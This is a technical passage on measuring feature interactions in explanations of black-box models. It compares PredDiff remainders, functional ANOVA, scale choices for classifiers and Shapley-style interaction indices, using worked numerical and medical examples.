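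The same problem affects interactions. Suppose the model is f = y, which does not depend on Z, and the data are the same as before. At (1, 1) the joint relevance is 1. If the analyst computes each group's relevance by holding the other group fixed and sampling the group conditional on it, the relevance of Y is 0.2 and the relevance of Z is 0. The remaining 0.8 is then counted as an interaction between Y and Z, even though the model does not use Z.

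Conditional draws can also hide an interaction. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) considers the function X₁ + X₂ + aX₁X₂, where the features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α. It computes the Shapley residual, which measures what the single-feature Shapley values leave unexplained. When both features equal 1, each component of this residual has the size of a/2 − (1 + a/2)α, which is half the interaction from conditional averages. For a = 2 and α = 0.5, the residual is zero because the effect of the correlation exactly cancels that of the term 2X₁X₂. If the analyst instead draws each feature independently of the other, D is 2.

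*Shapley Sets* (2023) distinguishes interaction in the data from interaction in the model. It states that marginal averages aren't affected by interaction in the data, and that both marginal and conditional averages reflect interaction in the model. This is true in that a product term in the model affects both averages, but the cancellation shows that an analyst can't always detect the term from the conditional average.

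The objection to independent draws is that they create unusual inputs. If the analyst fixes z = 1 and draws y' ignoring it, half of her queries go to (−1, 1), a pair that makes up 5% of the data. Suppose that a network returns y + z for matching pairs but returns 1 instead of 0 for the two mismatched ones. At (1, 1), each fixed relevance is then 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The joint relevance, with realistic pairs, is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, so the fixed remainder is 0.9. This correctly reflects that the network is no longer additive, but it depends heavily on outputs for unusual inputs. With draws given the other group, the error matters much less, and the remainder only rises from 1.6 to 1.7. However, the correlation had already produced the 1.6 when the network was additive.

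Conditioning on x reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Blücher and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that drawing Y without regard to z can produce unrealistic inputs when the features are strongly correlated, which they call inevitable. A four-corner difference always needs two inputs that combine an observed value of one group with a replacement value of the other. Blücher and colleagues also argue that PredDiff is less invasive than Shapley values because it replaces only the features under study. Shapley methods must also evaluate cases in which most features are unknown, and it is hard to build a model that fills in so many values realistically.

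Some researchers keep conditional averages and separate the effect of dependence afterwards. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies* divides each Shapley value into parts. For the additive function X₁ + X₂ with a correlation of 0.8, each feature has a Shapley value of 1 when both are observed at 1, and 0.4 of this comes from the dependence. *InstaSHAP* (2025) instead classifies interaction terms for correlated features as synergy or redundancy, depending on the sign of a covariance. In the example with f = y + z, the conditional interaction term is −0.8(y + z), which has a negative covariance with the prediction and so counts as redundancy. For f = yz, the term is yz − 0.8, which has a positive covariance and counts as synergy. This classification is right for both models, but a single label can't separate redundancy from synergy when both occur in the same term, as in X₁ + X₂ + 2X₁X₂.

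In the additive example, z adds little information about the prediction once y is known, which is better called "redundancy" than "interaction". To measure an interaction effect consistent with the no-interaction property, the analyst has to sample the two groups independently and should check how many of the resulting inputs resemble real cases.

### Generalized functional ANOVA

In 2007, Hooker generalized functional ANOVA to functions of dependent variables. In his version, an additive model has no interaction term and the calculation uses only realistic inputs. He was concerned that common diagnostics give too much weight to a function's behaviour where data rarely occur.

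Like the anchored decomposition, this version needs a condition to determine which effects belong to the interaction term. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues propose counting only "pure" interaction effects, which no function of fewer variables can represent.

For two groups at a fixed x, the decomposition again has the form f = f₀ + f_Y + f_Z + f_YZ. Hooker's version weights errors by the joint density of the data and imposes a condition called hierarchical orthogonality, which requires the interaction term to be uncorrelated with every function of Y alone and every function of Z alone. f_YZ therefore averages zero among cases that share any given y, and among cases that share any given z. The main effects average zero overall, but they may be correlated with each other.

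As in ordinary functional ANOVA, f₀ + f_Y + f_Z is the best additive approximation of f, but now under the actual data distribution. If f is additive, this approximation is f itself, so f_YZ is zero however strongly the groups depend on each other. For y + z, the main effects are y and z. Each contributes 1 to the prediction's variance of 3.6. The remaining 1.6 comes from the dependence between the groups and equals twice the covariance of the main effects.

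The conditional averages from the previous examples don't meet this condition. Their interaction term −0.8(y + z) should average zero among cases with y = 1, but it averages −0.8 × 1.8 = −1.44.

For f = yz, the generalized decomposition has f₀ = 0.8, no main effects, and the interaction term yz − 0.8, which is 0.2 at (1, 1) and −1.8 at (1, −1). The averaged remainders for pairs drawn together have the same values here because −1 and 1 are equally common in both groups. When the frequencies are unequal and the groups are dependent, the two methods give different results.

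*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives an explicit formula for features with a finite number of values. Each interaction term is built from a pattern of signs, with each sign divided by the probability of its combination of values. In the example, the sign is +1 for matching pairs and −1 for mismatched ones. Dividing by the probabilities and multiplying by 0.09 gives 0.09/0.45 = 0.2 and −0.09/0.05 = −1.8. Averaging over the data at a fixed y weights these values in proportion to the same probabilities. This cancels the division and leaves two terms of equal size and opposite sign, so the average is zero.

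For the network that returns 1 for mismatched pairs, the generalized interaction is −0.1 at the common input (1, 1) and 0.9 at the rare input (1, −1). The deviation from additivity now appears mainly at the rare inputs where it occurs, whereas the fixed remainder was 0.9 at the common input. An analyst who wants to understand typical predictions would probably find the generalized interaction more useful, but one who worries about what the network will do with an unusual patient should still look at the rare inputs directly.

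To use the decomposition, the analyst must be able to query the black box and must also know or estimate the joint distribution of the features, which has to cover all their combinations. For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every feature has a bounded range and that the joint density has a finite upper bound and a positive lower bound throughout. Under these assumptions, the decomposition exists and is unique, and the paper constructs it from polynomials divided by the marginal densities. But the positive lower bound excludes data in which some combinations are impossible, such as a 25-year-old with the medical history of an 80-year-old, because the density there is zero.

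For categorical features, a decomposition still exists when some combinations of values never occur, but it may not be unique. If two binary features are always equal, an effect can be assigned to either one without changing any prediction on the data. If the pair (1, 1) never occurs and the other three pairs do, every function on those three pairs is additive, so an interaction can't be detected from the data. In such cases, Ferrere and colleagues prefer the simplest decomposition and add interaction terms only when the main effects can't represent the function.

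Because of this preference, we can't conclude that a mushroom classifier is additive, even though main effects alone reproduced its output almost perfectly. The data set has 8,124 mushrooms, but their 22 features allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, so nearly all the combinations that could reveal an interaction are missing. By contrast, main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance for a model that classifies poker hands.

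Computation also limits the exact method. With complete coverage, it requires solving a system with one equation for each combination of values, which is practical up to about 10,000 combinations. For continuous features, Ferrere and colleagues estimate the densities from a sample and fit at most main effects and pair interactions. On six real data sets, these effects reproduced more than 80% of the variance of the models' predictions. The estimates have no accuracy guarantees yet, which Ferrere and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

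Dependence can also disrupt methods that start from the same conditions. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) uses curves to describe how one feature changes the slope of the prediction in another. It fits a separate curve for each interval of the second feature. If the interaction is linear in that feature, the curves should coincide. But each curve is centred on the cases in its own interval, and when the features are correlated, those cases differ between intervals. The curves then shift by different amounts, and the test can fail to recognize a linear interaction.

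## Classifiers and the scale on which effects add

A regression model can return any number, so it can add any part for Y to any part for Z. A classifier returns probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.1 before any tests, and a positive blood test or a positive scan would each raise it to 0.7 on its own. An additive model would give 1.3 for the two results together. If the tests make their errors independently of each other, Bayes' rule gives 0.98. With "no result" as the reference value, the four-corner difference is 0.98 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.32, even though each test carries the same weight of evidence with or without the other.

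*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) calls probabilities inherently non-additive, except for those of mutually exclusive events. It recommends instead explaining a classifier's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. Probabilities can be additive, as when an ensemble averages the outputs of two networks, one that reads only Y and one that reads only Z. But a classifier that combines independent evidence correctly usually does not produce additive probabilities, so raw probabilities are a poor scale for defining "no interaction".

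### Independence given the class

In PredDiff, Y and Z do not interact in a classifier if they are independent given the class c and the other features x:

p(y, z | c, x) = p(y | c, x) p(z | c, x)

Blücher and colleagues adapted this condition from Jakulin and Bratko's *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*, where it does not include x. Jakulin and Bratko give the example of two separate, imprecise measurements of the same quantity. The measurements tend to agree, so they are dependent, but someone who already knows the quantity itself learns nothing more about one measurement from the other.

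For regression, the no-interaction property depends only on the function f. The condition for classifiers also depends on the data, specifically on how often each combination of y and z occurs in each class. Two populations can therefore share the same classifier even if Y and Z are independent given the class in only one of them.

The relevance of a group is a log ratio of probabilities. With the other group fixed, it is

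R_fix(Y) = log₂ f(x, y, z) − log₂ E[f(x, y', z)]

where f is now the probability of one chosen class. The analyst averages the probabilities first and takes the logarithm afterwards. A relevance of 1 bit means that the observed value of Y doubles the probability compared with the average over its replacements. Because a probability of zero has no logarithm, Blücher and colleagues first replace each p by (pM + 1)/(M + K), where M is the number of training cases and K the number of classes.

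Subtracting the two fixed individual relevances from the joint relevance gives

Remainder = log₂ { E[f(x, y', z)] × E[f(x, y, z')] / ( f(x, y, z) × E[f(x, y', z')] ) }

As in regression with product replacement, the averaged remainder is the same number with the opposite sign.

Suppose that f is a product, G(x, y) × H(x, z). With product replacement, the average with both groups replaced is the average of G times the average of H. Every factor in the fraction then cancels, so the log ratio is log₂ 1 = 0. A multiplicative model therefore has no interaction under the log ratio, but only if the analyst draws y' and z' independently. Interaction in an additive regression model is zero even without independent draws.

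### Four classes, where the log ratio works

Suppose a classifier sorts patients by whether they have an infection and whether they have a fracture. The four resulting classes are equally likely, so the two conditions are independent. Blood test Y is right about the infection in 80% of cases, and X-ray Z is right about the fracture in 80%. For a patient with two positive results, the probability of the class "both" is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

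Replacing the blood test result with a positive or negative one, each equally likely, gives a probability of 0.64 or 0.16, which averages 0.4. Replacing the X-ray result in the same way also gives an average of 0.4, and replacing both gives 0.25. The table shows these four probabilities on three scales.

| Scale | Prediction | Y replaced | Z replaced | Both replaced | Fixed remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
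| Probability | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| Base-2 log probability | −0.64 | −1.32 | −1.32 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Base-2 log-odds | 0.83 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.58 | −0.42 |

On the log-probability scale, each test contributes 0.68 bits and both together contribute 1.36, so the interaction is zero. This is the intended result, because the two tests concern different conditions and are independent given the class. In this example, the no-interaction property rules out raw probabilities and log-odds but not log probabilities, as Blücher and colleagues conclude.

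The draws have to be independent even in this favourable case. If the two results matched in 90% of the replacement pairs, the average with both replaced would rise from 0.25 to 0.322, and the remainder would be −0.37 bits.

### Two classes, where it fails

Suppose there are two equally likely classes, infected and healthy, and two blood markers, Y and Z. Each marker is high (1) in 80% of infected patients and 20% of healthy ones. The markers are independent given the class, so they do not interact under PredDiff's definition.

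Both markers are high in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of infected patients and in 4% of healthy ones. For a patient with two high markers, the probability of infection is therefore 0.64/0.68 = 0.941. With one high marker it is 0.5, and with none it is 0.059. The product-replacement averages at (1, 1) are:

- With Y replaced: (0.941 + 0.5)/2 = 0.721, and the same with Z replaced.
- With both replaced: (0.941 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.059)/4 = 0.5.

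The remainder is log₂(0.721 × 0.721/(0.941 × 0.5)), which is about 0.14 bits instead of zero. For the same patient and the class "healthy", it is 1.41 bits. The 2021 paper by Blücher and colleagues includes an XOR classifier, whose features clearly do interact. This classifier gives a class a probability of 1 − ε when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and ε otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the remainder for the likely class is −0.85 bits. An analyst who looked only at the size of the remainders could therefore conclude that the two markers, which do not interact, interact more strongly than the XOR inputs.

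This contradicts the 2022 paper, in which Blücher and colleagues state that the remainder of a non-interacting classifier vanishes with product replacement. Their general formula for such a classifier, written here for a case without further features x, has two terms:

Remainder = log₂ { p(y, z)/(p(y) p(z)) } + log₂ Σ p(y', z' | c) × {p(y')/p(y' | z)} × {p(z')/p(z' | y)}

The sum runs over all values of y' and z'. In the marker example, the first term is log₂(0.34/0.25) = 0.44 and the second is −0.30, which again gives 0.14. Blücher and colleagues argue that both terms vanish if the replacement distribution factorises, since every fraction then equals 1. But the joint probabilities in the formula don't all come from the replacement distribution. Some come from the classifier itself, through Bayes' rule:

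f(x, y, z) = p(c | x) × {p(y | c, x)/p(y | x)} × {p(z | c, x)/p(z | x)} ÷ r(y, z)

where r(y, z) = p(y, z | x)/(p(y | x) p(z | x)). Without r, this would be a function of (x, y) times a function of (x, z), and the remainder would be zero. In the example, the first three factors are 0.5 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 1.28, which can't be a probability. Dividing by r = 1.36 brings it down to 0.941. The trained classifier has learned this correction, and the way an analyst draws replacement values doesn't remove it.

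So the proof also needs p(y, z | x) to factorise inside the classifier. Blücher and colleagues included this condition in their 2021 paper by requiring Y and Z to be independent given x in the data. In 2022 they instead required this independence in the replacement distribution, which is easier to satisfy but not sufficient for the proof. The counterexample is recalculated from their published formulas and is not itself a published finding.

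The 0.14 bits still have a meaning in a hypothetical population where the two markers are independent overall and the classifier still gives the correct probability of infection. Among infected patients in that population, each marker would be high in 72.1% of cases, but both would be high in 47.1% instead of 0.721 × 0.721 = 52.0%. The 0.14 is the log of the ratio between the last two percentages. Product replacement measures interaction in this hypothetical population, where the markers are no longer independent given the class.

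### The mutual information dilemma

The first term of the formula, 0.44, is the local mutual information of the two observed values. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Two high markers occur together in 34% of patients, compared with 25% under independence. This term doesn't involve the class, so it describes only the input data.

The term is the whole remainder if the analyst conditions fully, drawing each marker given the other. Averaging the prediction over replacement values of Y then gives the true probability of infection given a high Z, which is 0.8. Each marker has a relevance of log₂(0.941/0.8) = 0.23 bits, and subtracting both from the joint relevance of 0.91 bits leaves 0.44 bits. The 2022 derivation reverses the order of subtraction here, so its term has the opposite sign.

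The remainder would vanish if Y and Z were independent given x. But they are already independent given the class, and the simplest way for both conditions to hold is for Y or Z to reveal nothing about the class. Blücher and colleagues call this the local mutual information dilemma. An analyst has to either calculate the remainder, which is difficult in practice, or break the dependence between the groups and query the model on less realistic inputs. Calculating the remainder requires a model that provides probabilities for the inputs themselves, such as a normalizing flow, a generative neural network with an exact density.

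With two classes, there is no way around the dilemma. Let P be the probability of the first class given x. Under independence given the class,

p(y, z | x) − p(y | x) p(z | x) = P(1 − P) × {p(y | 1, x) − p(y | 2, x)} × {p(z | 1, x) − p(z | 2, x)}

In the example this is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, the difference between 34% and 25%. It is zero for all values only if one marker is equally common in both classes. With more than two classes, it can be zero even when Y and Z are both informative, as long as they separate the classes in different ways, as the blood test and the X-ray do.

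The second option doesn't solve the problem for the two markers either, because breaking their dependence leaves 0.14 bits. Subtracting the local mutual information from the fully conditioned remainder does give zero.

Shapley values based on log probabilities contain the same term. Blücher and colleagues show that when two features are independent given the class, each feature's Shapley value is the information it provides on its own minus half the local mutual information. In the example, this is 0.68 − 0.22 = 0.46 bits per marker. With raw probabilities, each feature's value also depends on what the classifier would predict from the other feature alone, which they take as a second argument for logarithms. This shows that log probabilities separate the two features better, but not that they remove the dependence in the data.

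Jakulin and Bratko consider the same overlap worth reporting. Their main measure, interaction information, is the information two features provide about the class together, minus the sum of what each provides alone. It is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. The fully conditioned remainder, averaged over all patients, is exactly the negative of this quantity. For the two markers, the average remainder is 0.096 bits, so the interaction information is −0.096 bits. Two tests for the same infection are partly redundant, which is useful to know when deciding whether to pay for both.

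### Averaging the log-odds directly

For the two-class example, an analyst can avoid the problem by transforming each output into log-odds before averaging. The log-odds compare the two classes, and Bayes' rule divides both class probabilities by the same p(y, z | x), which therefore cancels:

log-odds = log{p(1 | x)/p(2 | x)} + log{p(y | 1, x)/p(y | 2, x)} + log{p(z | 1, x)/p(z | 2, x)}

This is a function of (x, y) plus a function of (x, z), so it is additive between the groups, and everything that holds for regression applies. A naive Bayes classifier assumes that all features are independent given the class. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) uses the same sum, with one weighted term per feature, so each feature's Shapley value is its own term minus the term's average. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) adds that, for two classes, subtracting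 these averages shifts every individual's scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change the distances between individuals.

In the marker example, the base-2 log-odds are 4 with two high markers, 0 with one and −4 with none. Replacing one marker gives an average of 2, and replacing both gives 0. The relevances are 2 for each marker and 4 for the pair, so the remainder is zero. If the analyst averages the probabilities first and then converts the result to log-odds, replacing one marker gives 1.37 instead of 2, and the remainder is −1.27. Blücher and colleagues reject log-odds when the probabilities are averaged first, but their objection doesn't apply to averaging the log-odds directly.

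| Quantity and order | Four classes: infection and fracture | Two classes: two markers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.09 | 0 |
| Average probability, then take the log | 0 | 0.14 |
| Take the log, then average | 0 | 0.54 |
| Average probability, then take the log-odds | −0.42 | −1.27 |
| Take the log-odds, then average | −0.26 | 0 |

No row is zero for both classifiers, although both meet PredDiff's definition of no interaction. The raw probabilities give zero in the last column only because the numbers happen to be symmetric. If only 20% of patients were infected, the probabilities of infection would be 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.015, and their four-corner difference would be 0.42, although the log-odds would still be additive.

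With four classes, the log-odds aren't additive because they compare one class with all the others combined, and that mixture doesn't factorise. The log ratio of two individual classes' probabilities is additive whenever Y and Z are independent given the class, since p(y, z | x) cancels for any pair. For example, the log ratio of "both" to "fracture only" depends on the blood test but not on the X-ray. However, the analyst has to choose a second class, and the result applies only to that comparison.

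Averaging log-odds over conditional draws also generally gives a result that doesn't correspond to the probability of the class given only the remaining features. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes this distinction for models that predict whether a borrower will default, using the example of log-odds that are 0 or 4 with equal chance. In natural logarithms, the average log-odds are 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. With a single replacement value, averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities give equivalent results because there is only one value to average.

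Calibration also affects the scales differently. Blücher and colleagues calibrate their image classifier by temperature scaling, which multiplies the scores behind its probabilities by one constant. In a two-class model, this multiplies the log-odds by the same constant, so a model that is additive in log-odds remains additive. Halving the log-odds in the marker example would leave the log-odds remainder at zero but reduce the log-probability remainder from 0.14 to 0.08 bits.

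### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Statisticians faced this problem long before black-box explanation existed. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. In a simulation in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a significant interaction disappears when the regression uses the logarithm of the outcome. For binary outcomes, *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for differences in risk, in log risk and in log-odds.

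The choice of scale can reverse the sign of an interaction in real data. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer by Gustavsson and colleagues. Smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, people with substantial asbestos exposure had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both had 43.1 times the risk. The last figure would be 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9 if the effects added, and about 221 if they multiplied. The four-corner difference is therefore +12.2 for the relative risks and −2.4 for their base-2 logarithms. Only the departure from multiplication was statistically significant.

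The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. The additive scale is the right one for this question because the number of cancers matters. Berrington de González and Cox conclude that special help is unnecessary, because the data are consistent with smoking adding the same absolute risk whether or not people were exposed to asbestos. This is a weak basis for the decision, since the estimated increase from smoking is 32.9 among people exposed to asbestos and 20.7 among the others, and the 95% confidence interval for smokers exposed to asbestos runs from 20.1 to 88.6.

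As with XOR, a change of scale can't remove an interaction that reverses an effect. In a study of British women, a type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk among obese women. Berrington de González and Cox warn against counting only such reversals as interactions, because reversals are rare and an analyst would overlook important differences in the size of effects.

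An interaction can also survive every change of scale without an effect reversing. In the OR function, raising one input from 0 to 1 changes the output if the other input is 0 and does nothing if it is 1. After any strictly increasing transformation t of the output, the four-corner difference is t(0) − t(1), which is never zero. An interaction therefore doesn't depend on the scale when an effect is present in one context and absent in another.

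For Berrington de González and Cox, interpretability comes before additivity. A cube root might remove an interaction, but it makes little sense unless the outcome is something like a volume. By the same standard, the best scale for a classifier depends on the question:

- Raw probabilities suit questions about how many people a decision affects.
- Log ratios of averaged probabilities suit questions about how much information a group provides about a class.
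- Directly averaged log-odds suit questions about how a two-class model combines its evidence.

An interaction score for a classifier is hard to interpret unless the analyst reports the class, the scale, the order of averaging and transforming, and how she drew the replacement values. She can calculate all five versions in the table from the same model outputs, so she can compare them without querying the model again. If she also reports the original prediction and the three averaged probabilities, readers can calculate the three versions in which averaging comes first.

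## Other contexts, more groups and whole-model measures

The remainders so far, on any scale, measure the interaction in one context, where every feature in X keeps its observed value. If the interaction between Y and Z depends on X, it can differ in another context.

In the regression model f = xyz, suppose the three inputs are independent and have mean zero. If the analyst knows x, the output averages zero when y, z or both are replaced, so the average four-corner difference D is xyz. If she first averages X out of the model, the reduced model is E[x']yz = 0, so D is also 0. At x = y = z = 2, the interaction between Y and Z is therefore 8 when x is known and 0 when X is averaged out.

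Both numbers are correct. In the earlier example of two drugs that interact only in patients with poor kidney function, suppose that D is 10 for these patients, that they make up a fifth of all patients, and that kidney function is independent of which drugs people take. For a patient with healthy kidneys, D is 0 in the observed context but 2 with kidney function averaged out. The 2 would be more useful to a doctor who must prescribe before the kidney test comes back.

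### The Shapley interaction index

Another option is to average over many contexts. Let D(S) be the average four-corner difference when the analyst knows the features in a set S and averages out all the others outside Y and Z. For two single features Y and Z in a model with n features, the Shapley interaction index is

I(Y, Z) = Σ [s! (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × D(S)

The sum runs over all subsets S of the other n − 2 features, and s is the number of features in S. Each weight is the probability of picking S if we first choose a size from 0 to n − 2 and then a set of that size, both uniformly at random, so the weights add up to 1. With four features, the empty context and the full one get a weight of 1/3 each, and the two contexts with one known feature get 1/6 each.

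For f = xyz there are only two contexts, X unknown and X known, each with weight 1/2, so the index is 0/2 + xyz/2 = xyz/2. In the drug example, if kidney function is the only other feature, the index is (2 + 0)/2 = 1 for a patient with healthy kidneys and (2 + 10)/2 = 6 for one with poor kidneys. The drugs do not interact in the patient with healthy kidneys, even though her index is 1, so a doctor who took the index as describing her would be misled.

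The index has the no-interaction property if the analyst uses marginal averages, as explained earlier. But it can also be zero when the two features interact in every context. Suppose a hospital alarm goes off when at least two of three blood markers, X, Y and Z, are high. A patient has high levels of all three, and the replacement value for each is "low". If X is low, the alarm needs both Y and Z to be high, so the four-corner difference for Y and Z is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If X is high, either Y or Z is enough, so the difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The index for Y and Z is the average of these two differences, which is 0.

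### A group as one player

In game theory, where these indices come from, the features are players who join a coalition one at a time. An analyst interested in groups can treat each group as one player, so that a context contains all of a group or none of it. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) calls the result a reduced game. The formula for the index stays the same, but n is now the number of players instead of the number of features.

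How the analyst groups the features in X affects the weights, and therefore the index. For f = abyz, with independent inputs that average zero, D(S) is zero unless S contains both a and b. The index for Y and Z is then abyz/2 if a and b form one player, and abyz/3 if they are separate players. The PredDiff remainder is the same in both cases, because it only uses the context in which both a and b are known.

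Splitting one of the two groups under study also affects the Shapley index. In f = abcz, the index between the group {a, b} and z is abcz/2, but the indices between a and z and between b and z are abcz/3 each, which add up to 2abcz/3. Patel and colleagues object to this because, if one parser keeps "isn't" whole and another cuts it into "is" and "n't", they want the influences of the two pieces to add up to that of the whole word. They therefore recommend the Banzhaf interaction index, which gives all contexts the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻² for a pair. With this index, the two separate values in the example are abcz/4 each, and the value for the group is abcz/2. Patel and colleagues prove that this is the only index that meets their four conditions, one of which is this rule for merging features. The rule is attractive for word pieces, where the division is arbitrary, but matters less for features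 such as age and blood pressure, which nobody would split.

### The Shapley-Taylor index and Tsang's score

The Shapley interaction indices don't add up to the prediction. For f = xyz, the three pairs alone add up to 1.5xyz. The Shapley-Taylor index corrects this. The analyst chooses a largest set size k, and the values of all sets up to that size add up to the difference between the prediction and its reference or average. Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley Values*, print its formula next to those of several related indices. Sets smaller than k are measured only in the empty context. For a set of k features, a context of size s gets the weight

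(k/n) / C(n − 1, s)

where C(n − 1, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n − 1. With n = 3 and k = 2, the weight is 2/3 for the empty context and 1/3 for the one with X known. Each pair in xyz then gets xyz/3, and the three pairs add up to xyz.

With k = 3, each pair gets 0 and the set of all three gets xyz. Patel and colleagues criticize this using the function c·x₁x₂x₃, with all inputs at 1 and a reference of 0. A larger c makes any two features interact more strongly when the third is present, but the pair's value stays at 0. This objection is fair if a pair's value is read as the strength of its interaction, but weaker if the values are read together as a division of the prediction, because the set of all three then accounts for the full c. The paper gives the pair's Banzhaf index as c, but its own formula gives c/2.

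Tsang and colleagues use just two contexts for their detection score. In one, all other features keep their observed values, and in the other, all of them take the values of a neutral reference. For features i and j, the analyst computes the four-corner difference between observed and reference values in each context, divides it by the two step sizes, squares the result and takes the mean:

Score = ½ [(four-corner difference, others observed)/(hᵢhⱼ)]² + ½ [(four-corner difference, others at reference)/(hᵢhⱼ)]²

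where hᵢ is the distance between the observed and reference values of feature i, and hⱼ is the same for j. Because of the squares, the two contexts can't cancel. In the alarm example the score is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, although the Shapley index is 0. But the sign is lost, and the score depends on the units of the features. It is also undefined if a feature is already at its reference value.

Tsang and colleagues regard the average over every mixture of observed and reference values as the thorough measure, but they leave out the mixtures because their number doubles with each extra feature. In their example, a film review with the words "bad", "terrible", "awful" and "horrible", the reference is a row of blank tokens, and they consider it unlikely that a blank interacts with particular words. This is plausible for blanks but less so for medical data, where a reference value such as "no diabetes"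 has its own meaning. In the model a(1 − b)yz, with every feature observed at 1 and a reference of 0, y and z interact only if a is 1 and b is 0. Their score is 0 because a and b are both 1 in one of the two contexts and both 0 in the other. The Shapley index, which includes the mixtures, is 1/6.

The table compares the measures on the two three-feature models. For xyz, the reference value of each feature is zero.

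| Measure of Y and Z | Weight, X unknown | Weight, X known | f = xyz | Alarm, all markers high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D with X averaged out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D with X observed | 0 | 1 | xyz | −1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 1/2 | xyz/2 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, k = 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | xyz/3 | 1/3 |
| Tsang's score | 1/2, squared | 1/2, squared | x²/2 | 1 |

For the alarm, the results range from −1 to 1, even though every row uses the same two differences. An interaction value is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states the context.

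### Pure, partial and full effects

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* sorts explanation methods by two choices. The first is the context, meaning which other features are known. A pure interaction leaves all other features unknown, a full interaction has all of them known, and a partial interaction averages over contexts. The second is whether to replace unknown features with a baseline (a reference value), draws from their marginal distribution, or draws from their distribution conditional on the known features.

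The paper illustrates the contexts with the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where the features are independent and have mean zero. The pure interaction of x₁ and x₂ is x₁x₂. The full interaction is x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, because it includes every term that contains both features. A partial interaction is x₁x₂ plus a fraction of x₁x₂x₃, and that fraction is one half for the Shapley interaction index.

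| | Baseline | Marginal draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Tsang's reference context | Functional ANOVA term for the pair | The same term, from conditional averages |
| Partial | Shapley-Taylor index | Shapley interactions, marginal | Shapley interactions, conditional |
| Full | Tsang's observed context | D with X observed | PredDiff interaction, according to the paper |

Computing a pure or full interaction of two features requires only four average predictions. Computing a partial interaction exactly requires an average prediction for every subset of the features, so it may have to be approximated. There are 1,024 such averages with 10 features and more than a million with 20.

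The paper is right to call the PredDiff interaction a full effect, since it holds all of X at observed values, but the interaction does not belong under conditional draws as the paper defines them. The paper's definition draws unknown features given all the known ones, whereas Blücher and colleagues draw each group given x alone. The two definitions agree on the original prediction and on the average with both groups replaced, but not on the two averages with only one group replaced. In the earlier example of y + z with correlated inputs, the interaction is −1.6 under the paper's definition and 0 under that of Blücher and colleagues.

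The no-interaction property depends on this difference, so PredDiff belongs between the columns, because it conditions on X but not on the other group. The misplacement is understandable, since Blücher and colleagues themselves equate their shielded joint effect with the difference that the Shapley interaction index averages. But they define Shapley values with draws that condition on every known feature, so in general the two quantities are equal only if Y and Z are independent given x. The scheme correctly places PredDiff's ordinary relevances, which condition on everything except the group itself.

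### Three groups

With a third group W, the joint relevance of all three splits into seven terms: three individual relevances, three pair remainders and one three-way remainder. To write them down, let A with a subscript be the average prediction when the analyst replaces the groups in the subscript and leaves everything else at observed values. The original prediction is A₀. In the fixed version, the terms are:

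- Y alone: A₀ − A_Y
- Z alone: A₀ − A_Z
- W alone: A₀ − A_W
- Y and Z: A_Y + A_Z − A_YZ − A₀
- Y and W: A_Y + A_W − A_YW − A₀
- Z and W: A_Z + A_W − A_ZW − A₀
- All three: A₀ − A_Y − A_Z − A_W + A_YZ + A_YW + A_ZW − A_YZW

The individual, pair and three-way terms sum to the joint relevance, A₀ − A_YZW. The individual terms add A₀ three times, the pair terms subtract it three times and the three-way term adds it once, so one A₀ remains. A_Y is subtracted once, added twice and subtracted once more, so it cancels, as do A_Z and A_W. Each average with two groups replaced is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels too. A_YZW is subtracted once, in the three-way term.

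The three-way remainder is zero if the model is a sum of parts that each leave out at least one group, such as g(y, z) + h(z, w) + k(y, w). This extends the no-interaction property to three groups.

Suppose f = yz + wyz, with y = 3, z = 2 and w = 1, and independent draws that average zero. The prediction is 12. Replacing W alone gives an average of 6, and every other replacement gives 0. The averaged version measures each term with the groups outside it averaged out:

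| Term | Fixed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 12 | 0 |
| Z | 12 | 0 |
| W | 6 | 0 |
| Y and Z | −12 | 6 |
| Y and W | −6 | 0 |
| Z and W | −6 | 0 |
| Y, Z and W | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 12 | 12 |

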